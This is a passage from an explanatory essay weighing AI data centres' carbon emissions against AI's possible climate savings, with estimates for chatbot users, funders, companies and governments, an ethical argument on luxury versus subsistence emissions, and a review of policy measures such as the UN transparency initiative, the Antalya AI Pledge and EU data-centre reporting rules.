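| Balance with half the savings | −10 | +630 |

Spencer and Singh warn against combining these effects into a single forecast, because the evidence for data-centre demand is much stronger than the evidence for the other two. The sums still help show what the answer depends on. AI clearly reduces emissions only if adoption is wide and the extra growth is modest or runs on clean energy. Wide adoption and fast growth may occur together, since companies that use AI to save energy will probably also use it to produce more.

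Adoption is the most doubtful of these conditions. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which supply the data many tools need. Many utilities also earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have more reason to build a new power line than to buy software that would make the line unnecessary. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, and that without the right conditions the total effect could be marginal even in 2035.

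### Do possible savings excuse emissions now?

Data centres emit CO2 today, while most of the emissions savings from AI are still hypothetical. illuminem, summarising an article from *MIT Technology Review*, warns that AI's promised climate benefits could become an "overhyped offset". An offset is a cut elsewhere that a company counts against its own emissions. It doesn't make up for those emissions if the cut never happens or would have happened anyway.

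Delay in achieving AI's savings also uses up the carbon budget. If those savings rose evenly from almost nothing to 350 million tonnes in 2035, equal to data centres' emissions that year, they would total about 1.9 billion tonnes over the decade. Data centres would emit 2.65 billion tonnes over the same period.

Even if the savings were certain, they would not justify avoidable emissions. A model that improves wind forecasts works equally well on clean power, so the forecasts don't depend on burning gas. If all data centres ran on additional clean power, the world would keep the 1,400 million tonnes of savings and avoid most of the 350 million tonnes of emissions.

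Stern and colleagues nevertheless consider the case for using AI in the climate transition "imperative", and want governments to direct it towards public goods instead of leaving its uses to the market. In 2025 the IEA judged fears of AI speeding up climate change to be "overstated", as Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reported. Possible savings matter to a government considering limits on AI as a whole, because broad limits could also slow the useful tools, but they matter much less when it is deciding whether a new data centre may burn gas.

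## Should AI compute be a climate priority?

Whether AI compute should be a climate priority depends on who is deciding. One person's ordinary chatbot use emits too little to matter. An AI company chooses where its data centres get their power, so it should treat their emissions as a high priority. For climate funders and governments, the answer depends on what they could change and where.

### Four decisions

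A person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day uses about 1.1 kWh a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh per query. Generating that electricity emits about as much CO2 as driving a typical American car for one mile. Andy Masley, who has blogged at length on the subject, concludes that worrying about personal chatbot use distracts people from choices that matter far more, such as how they travel and heat their homes.

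Companies build data centres for paying customers, so a subscriber is arguably responsible for more than the electricity behind each answer. Suppose all of a $20 monthly subscription went into new AI data centres. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a year's fees would buy 8 watts of capacity. Running at 70% load for five years on average US power, that capacity would cause about 90 kg of emissions, or 0.6% of an average American's annual emissions. Investors also fund data centres before subscribers have paid for them, so the true figure could be several times higher, though still a small part of most Americans' footprints.

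Masley's argument is weaker for people who use agents all day. At the pace Hausfather logged over eight weeks, a year of his prompts would use about 1,100 kWh and emit roughly 410 kg of CO2. That is a thousand times as much as the ten daily questions and about 3% of an average American's emissions. Someone who works this way has some reason to count these emissions, though a car or a gas boiler will usually matter more.

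A climate funder wants the largest cut in emissions per dollar, so a sector's size matters less than whether a grant would change its emissions. A 1 GW data centre running on its own gas plant at 70% load emits about 3 million tonnes a year. Suppose a $2 million campaign could persuade the developer to use additional clean power instead for ten years. With a 5% chance of success, the expected cost would be about $1.30 per tonne avoided, which is very cheap. With a 0.1% chance, it would be about $67 per tonne, and higher if the developer built the gas plant somewhere else. Nobody has measured these chances, so a funder would have to judge each campaign separately.

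For a government, making AI compute a climate priority means devoting legislative time, officials' attention and scarce grid connections to it. Ireland has good reason to do so, because data centres use more than a fifth of its metered electricity. So does the United States, where they will account for almost half the growth in electricity demand to 2030. A country with no large data centres and little electricity has more urgent problems.

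An AI company can't excuse its emissions by saying they are a small share of the world's, since nearly every company could say the same. It can also afford to cut them. If clean power cost 5 cents more per kWh than gas power, using it would have added $15.5 million, or about 3%, to the cost of training Grok 4.

Waiting for clean power costs companies the most. Leaving a 100 MW site idle for a year would waste about $600 million of equipment and avoid about 300,000 tonnes of emissions from on-site gas, which is $2,000 per tonne avoided. A company that arranges its power before ordering the chips can avoid most of this cost, though it may still fall behind its rivals.

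A company can meet a target for cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity even as its emissions rise. According to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026), Amazon's new target is to cut this intensity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If its electricity use tripled over the same period, Amazon could meet the target and still emit 5% more carbon from electricity.

### The case for

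UN Secretary-General António Guterres bases his case largely on how fast data centres' power use is growing. He warned in June 2026 that they could use more power by 2030 than all but five countries, EM360Tech (2026) reports. Critics can reply that emissions growing quickly from a low base are still low, and that even if data centres made the same cuts as everyone else, the rest of the world's task would be hardly any easier. They are right about the size of the problem, but there is still reason to act early, because developers are now choosing sites and power sources for buildings that will run for decades, and governments can influence those choices much more cheaply before construction than afterwards.

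Gas plants are the clearest case for making AI compute a climate priority. "An AI boom cannot be allowed to become a fossil fuel boom," Bruce Douglas of the Global Renewables Alliance told The Verge, as quoted by allAfrica. Old fossil fuel plants are a danger as well as new ones. Data-centre capacity in the EU will grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030, which The Irish Times (2026) notes could keep old plants running longer.

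Developers answer that they need on-site gas only until they get a grid connection. If a 1 GW site burned gas for five years and then kept the turbines as backup, it would emit about 15 million tonnes of CO2, compared with about 90 million over 30 years of full use. Regulators can hold developers to the shorter period by putting an end date in the permit. Without one, a company that has already paid for its turbines will keep using them whenever gas is cheaper than grid power.

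A third argument is that action is easier to target because a few rich companies make most of the decisions. According to a report released during COP31, more than 400 very large American data centres together emit about as much CO2 as Denmark. Denmark emits roughly 30 million tonnes a year, so the average site emits about 75,000 tonnes, as much as some 16,000 American cars. It should be easier to persuade one company to change a site's power supply than to get 16,000 drivers to replace their cars.

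But rich companies are also good at resisting pressure. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, got a secrecy clause into the EU's rules on data-centre reporting. Campaigners have few targets, but each has lawyers, lobbyists and the option of building in another country. The argument works best where a regulator already controls something the company needs, such as a grid connection.

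Others object that AI's benefits and burdens fall on different people. UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) describes the costs and benefits as often unfairly distributed across communities and generations. People who live beside gas turbines breathe the exhaust whether or not they use AI, and people in poor countries face climate damage from computing that mostly serves richer countries.

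The same is true of flying, driving and most of what rich countries consume, so this doesn't set AI apart. But it does show that a single climate policy can't deal with every burden. A wind farm in another state would reduce a company's contribution to global warming, but it wouldn't help residents near the company's gas turbines, who need limits on local air pollution and a say in the planning decision.

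The last argument for making AI compute a climate priority is that much of the data on its energy use is secret. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University's research, says that "we cannot properly manage what we do not measure". But outsiders already know enough to judge the overall scale. Estimates of AI's electricity use in 2025 differ by a factor of about two, and no figure in that range would make AI a leading cause of climate change. Secrecy does much more harm locally, where a planner needs to know how much power a data centre will draw from a substation. This is a good reason to require disclosure, which is inexpensive, but it doesn't give much reason to assume that the undisclosed figures are terrible.

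### The case against

The IEA puts data centres at less than 1% of global emissions, and other sectors emit far more. Transport emits roughly 8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, heating buildings about 4 billion and making steel nearly 3 billion, while food production causes between a quarter and a third of all greenhouse gas emissions. Cutting transport emissions by just over 2% would save as much CO2 as switching off every data centre in the world.

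Where to spend more time and money on cutting emissions depends on more than the size of each source. Cutting emissions from heating means replacing equipment in hundreds of millions of homes, and governments have worked on it for decades. A rule for new data centres would affect a few hundred projects, many of them still only planned. The comparison does show, however, that AI causes less warming than transport or food.

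Another objection is that governments should clean up the grid, which cuts emissions from every use of electricity at once. A carbon price or a clean power standard treats a kilowatt-hour for AI the same as one for a hospital, so no official has to decide which uses deserve power. Either policy would also cover the next industry that grows quickly. Cleaning up the grid is probably the best single policy for reducing emissions from grid electricity.

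Relying on grid policy alone to limit AI's emissions leaves two gaps. A policy aimed at utilities may not cover data centres that generate their own power, and demand that grows faster than clean supply keeps coal and gas plants open, which delays cleaning the grid. A government with a strict carbon price on all fuel would have little need for special rules on AI, but most governments don't have one.

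Masley also argues that attention is limited, and that the climate movement could put the time it spends shaming chatbot users to better use. He is right about shaming, but opposing a particular gas plant can bring in people who have never campaigned on climate before. There was also no sign at COP31 that AI crowded out larger issues. The talks broke down over fossil fuels and finance, and AI wasn't among the formal items that Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists. In September, the Common Dreams opinion article *Data Centers Are Surging Energy Demand* (2026) had criticized that omission.

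The remaining objection is that AI's electricity is used to produce something valuable. In 2023 the EPA estimated that each tonne of CO2 does about $190 of damage. By that estimate, training Grok 4 caused about $29 million of damage, or 6% of what the run cost. If the model was worth what xAI spent on it, its value far exceeded the climate damage from training it.

This supports charging AI companies for the damage more than it supports leaving them alone, since they could pay and still go ahead. The people who would bear the damage also aren't the ones who benefit. What a company will spend on a model depends partly on how much money its investors have, so it is an unreliable guide to how much the model helps anyone.

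### Luxury and subsistence

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, the Indian environmentalists who argued for equal shares of the atmosphere, also objected to counting the "survival emissions" of the poor alongside the "luxury emissions" of the rich. The American philosopher Henry Shue developed the idea in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), which criticised plans to cut greenhouse gases wherever it was cheapest. Such plans might cut methane from poor farmers' rice fields while rich people kept driving large cars. Shue thought it unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others could keep luxuries, even if the total cost was lower.

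Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. The world can emit only a limited amount of CO2 within any climate target.
2. People have a stronger claim to emissions that meet basic needs than to emissions that don't.
3. Most of AI's emissions don't meet basic needs.
4. When the two compete, AI's emissions should therefore give way.

The third step is the most open to dispute. A clinic might use AI to read X-rays where there is no radiologist, and a farmer might use it to identify a crop disease. The same chips may handle both medical questions and entertainment, so no one can label a whole data centre as luxury or subsistence. But current AI use is mostly office work, programming, advertising, entertainment and research, largely in countries where basic needs are already met. People could lose much of it and still have food, light and medical care. So the third step seems true today,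 though it may become less true if health services come to depend on AI.

If the argument succeeds, emissions from AI differ morally from emissions from powering a family's first lights and refrigerator. Governments and lenders should not refuse a poor country a gas plant for basic supply on climate grounds while allowing gas plants for data centres. If someone has to wait for a turbine or pay more for cleaner power, it should be the data centre's operator. AI companies and their customers should also pay for cutting AI's emissions, with none of the cost passed on to poor households through their electricity bills.

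The argument also applies to most flights, large cars and steak dinners, which are luxuries in Shue's sense and together emit far more than AI. Someone who objects to AI on these grounds should object at least as strongly to them.

The argument also concerns emissions, so it largely does not apply to a data centre that runs on additional clean power. The exception is where electricity is scarce. When Kenya cuts power to some neighbourhoods in the evening, a data centre that stays on uses electricity that people need, however clean the source. The same reasoning then applies to kilowatt-hours instead of emissions, and it favours switching off the data centre first.

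An economist might reply that an emissions cut helps the climate equally no matter who makes it, so if an AI company pays for larger cuts elsewhere, the climate benefits and the company keeps its computers. This is fair if the payment funds something like replacing a coal plant and the people affected gain from it, but unfair in the way Shue described if the cheapest cut available is to keep poor people from using more energy.

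### What has been proposed, and where it stands

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN transparency initiative, with renewable power by 2030 | a request to companies since June 2026 |
| Antalya AI Pledge | voluntary, launched in November 2026 and open until COP32 |
| EU reporting of energy use | compulsory, but figures for single sites are confidential |
| EU rating scheme | the Commission adopted the rules in September 2026, and the first labels are due in 2027 |
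| EU minimum efficiency standards | consultation until 14 December 2026, proposal due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Halt to large data centres in Europe | a demand by campaigners |
| Duty to fund new clean power | no international rule |
| Levy for electricity access | an idea only |

### The UN's call for renewable power

Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in London on 23 June 2026. He asked major AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land footprints and to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. The UN's wider energy plan, summarised in its *Climate crisis*, refers to requiring companies to do both, but only governments, not the UN, could impose this.

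Disclosure is the stronger half of the initiative, because companies already meter most of their electricity and could publish the figures at little cost. The figures would be most useful if every company counted the same things, reported location-based emissions and separated AI from other computing.

The deadline for renewable power is harder to defend. Michael Thomas, founder of the market research firm Cleanview, told Axios that "there's no way to power every data center with renewable energy by 2030" (*UN's renewable-powered AI goal meets physical reality*, 2026). He said doing so would mean removing fossil fuels from most of the world's grids in under five years. Guterres, however, calls the goal "possible and perfectly reasonable".

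Whether data centres can run on renewable energy by 2030 depends on whether the supply must match their electricity use over a year or at every hour. The IEA expects renewables to supply more than a third of data centres' electricity in 2030, leaving up to about 630 of 950 TWh to come from other sources. Replacing that over a year would take about 360 GW of extra solar farms, roughly 70% of what the world now builds annually. At $0.7 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $250 billion, much less than the five largest technology companies expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone. Companies could therefore probably match their annual use if they started at once. Matching it at every site and every hour would also take enormous numbers of batteries and power lines, and Thomas is surely right that they can't all be ready by 2030.

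Thomas calls buying clean-energy credits from around the world "largely an accounting exercise", which is fair unless the purchases pay for additional clean power.

The goal also leaves out nuclear power. A UN spokesman told Axios that the initiative isn't meant to exclude other choices by governments. A goal of carbon-free power would be easier to meet, particularly at night, and would do the climate just as much good.

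### What COP31 decided

COP31 adopted no binding limits on AI. Its Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an overall agreement, the "Antalya pact", but the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. The pact contained no clear commitments to curb fossil fuels or increase climate finance. Countries also failed to agree on a proposed $120 billion target for helping poorer countries adapt to climate change, but they adopted more limited decisions, including one on support for countries hit by climate disasters.

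About 80 countries backed a voluntary goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035, up from about 23% today. The goal makes clean power for AI more pressing, since electric cars, heat pumps and factories will need the same new supply.

The Turkish presidency and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's technology agency, launched another voluntary side agreement, the Antalya AI Pledge, on 16 November. ITU (2026) says signatories commit to "measurable actions", but the text of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is much looser. It calls for action on clean power and efficient buildings, responsible design and purchasing, reporting, and support for climate uses of AI in developing countries. It sets no numerical targets in any of these four areas and states that its aims "create no new obligations".

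Governments can also tick optional commitments in an annex, including commitments to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose their energy use and to "progressively require" low-emission power for AI infrastructure. A government that passed a law to carry out the second would achieve something substantial, but the pledge sets no penalty for governments that tick it and do nothing. Signatories are to review their collective progress at each year's climate conference from COP32, at the end of 2027, until 2030.

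The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, nine of them from countries. South Korea was the only one of the nine with a large AI industry, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. Amazon declined to comment, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond to questions. The United States did not attend the conference, and neither it nor China signed the pledge. The two countries will account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030, so the pledge can do little about most of that growth for now.

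In the World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), Evan Tachovsky approves of the pledge's direction but says it lacks ways to hold anyone to account. He also criticises it for leaving out safeguards for water and air quality and a role for local communities in decisions. He wants compulsory disclosure, clean power for data centres and a requirement that companies pay for their own grid upgrades.

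### Compulsory reporting in the EU

Since 2023, EU law has required data centres with a power demand above 500 kW to report their energy performance, according to the European Commission. The public can see only combined figures. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* found that the clause making each site's data confidential closely matched text proposed by Microsoft and DigitalEurope. The clause applies even to requests under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees access to environmental information. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that members of the European Parliament consider the clause unlawful and have demanded that the Commission drop it.

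Technology companies say the secrecy protects their commercial interests. A rival could use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing it does. But for the largest sites, anyone can already make a fair estimate from satellite images of the cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does. The clause therefore probably withholds more information from local residents than from competitors.

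The new rating scheme may make public some of the information that the clause keeps hidden. It would label individual data centres on their energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, on-site clean power and ability to reduce demand when the grid is short of power, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The Commission adopted the rules on 21 September, and the Parliament and member states then had two months to object.

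The industry association CCIA objects that the EU's data centre rating scheme ignores engineering and geography (Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). A data centre in southern Spain does need more cooling than one in Finland. The Commission says it wants the scheme to help people compare sites within the same region, which would address part of this complaint.

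Ratings and efficiency standards can't do much about growth. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 would save 20% of its electricity, but the EU's data-centre capacity is set to rise by more than 130% in five years. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) presents the measures as a way to make that growth more sustainable. None of the measures would show how much of a site's electricity goes to AI.

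### Caps and moratoria

Local groups in many European countries planned protests for 6–7 November 2026 to demand an immediate halt to large data centres, according to Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026). The EU, by contrast, wants to triple its data centre capacity.

A temporary halt on new data centres would give governments time to write rules for them. But when Singapore tried one, much of the investment moved to Johor, where the grid relies on gas and coal. A halt in Europe could likewise move construction to places with dirtier power, though it would still help a town whose grid is overloaded.

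Grid operators could also make better use of the capacity they have already promised. Dutch data centres use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved, according to research cited in SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*. Reclaiming some of the unused capacity would free up connections for homes and factories without banning anything. Data centre operators would object that they need room to grow, so regulators would have to give them a fair deadline for using what they have reserved.

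A cap on data centres' emissions would be better targeted than a halt to construction, because it would limit sites that burn gas while letting clean ones grow. Neither Ireland's nor the UK's climate law sets such a cap.

### Paying for new clean power

Requiring data centre companies to fund new clean power would address their emissions most directly. Over a year, a 1 GW data centre at 70% load uses as much electricity as 3.5 GW of solar farms generate. Building those farms would cost about $2.5 billion, or 8% of the typical cost of the data centre, and the company could use or sell the electricity. Batteries and power lines would cost extra.

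Such a rule would work only if the power were additional and came from a grid that could supply the site, preferably during the hours the site uses it. Malaysia's 30% renewable minimum is a weaker version. A strict rule could make it harder for other buyers to get land and grid connections for clean power projects, so governments would also need to speed up approvals.

### A levy for electricity access

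A levy on data centres could help pay for electricity in places that lack it. The IEA estimates that universal access in sub-Saharan Africa would take about $6.2 billion a year in grants and cheap finance. A levy of 4 cents per kWh on AI-focused data centres, or 1.3 cents on all data centres, would have raised that amount in 2025. The higher rate would have added only about 2.5% to the cost of training Grok 4.

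The case for a levy rests on AI companies' ability to pay, so it applies to other rich industries too. The UN's energy plan, for example, proposes taxing fossil fuel profits to support vulnerable communities. Charging AI companies for carbon instead of electricity would be easier to justify on grounds of responsibility, and it would reward them for using clean power. But the revenue would shrink as they cut emissions, so the charge would be a poor source of long-term funding for power lines.

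Most of the money would have to come from countries that show no interest in paying. Europe's data centres used about 65 TWh in 2024, so a European levy of 1.3 cents per kWh would raise roughly $0.8 billion a year, an eighth of what Africa needs. That would still add substantially to the region's outside funding for new connections, which was under $2.5 billion in 2023. It would connect the most people in the fragile states and rural areas that private investors avoid, where $100 million in grants could buy basic $100 solar kits for about a million households.
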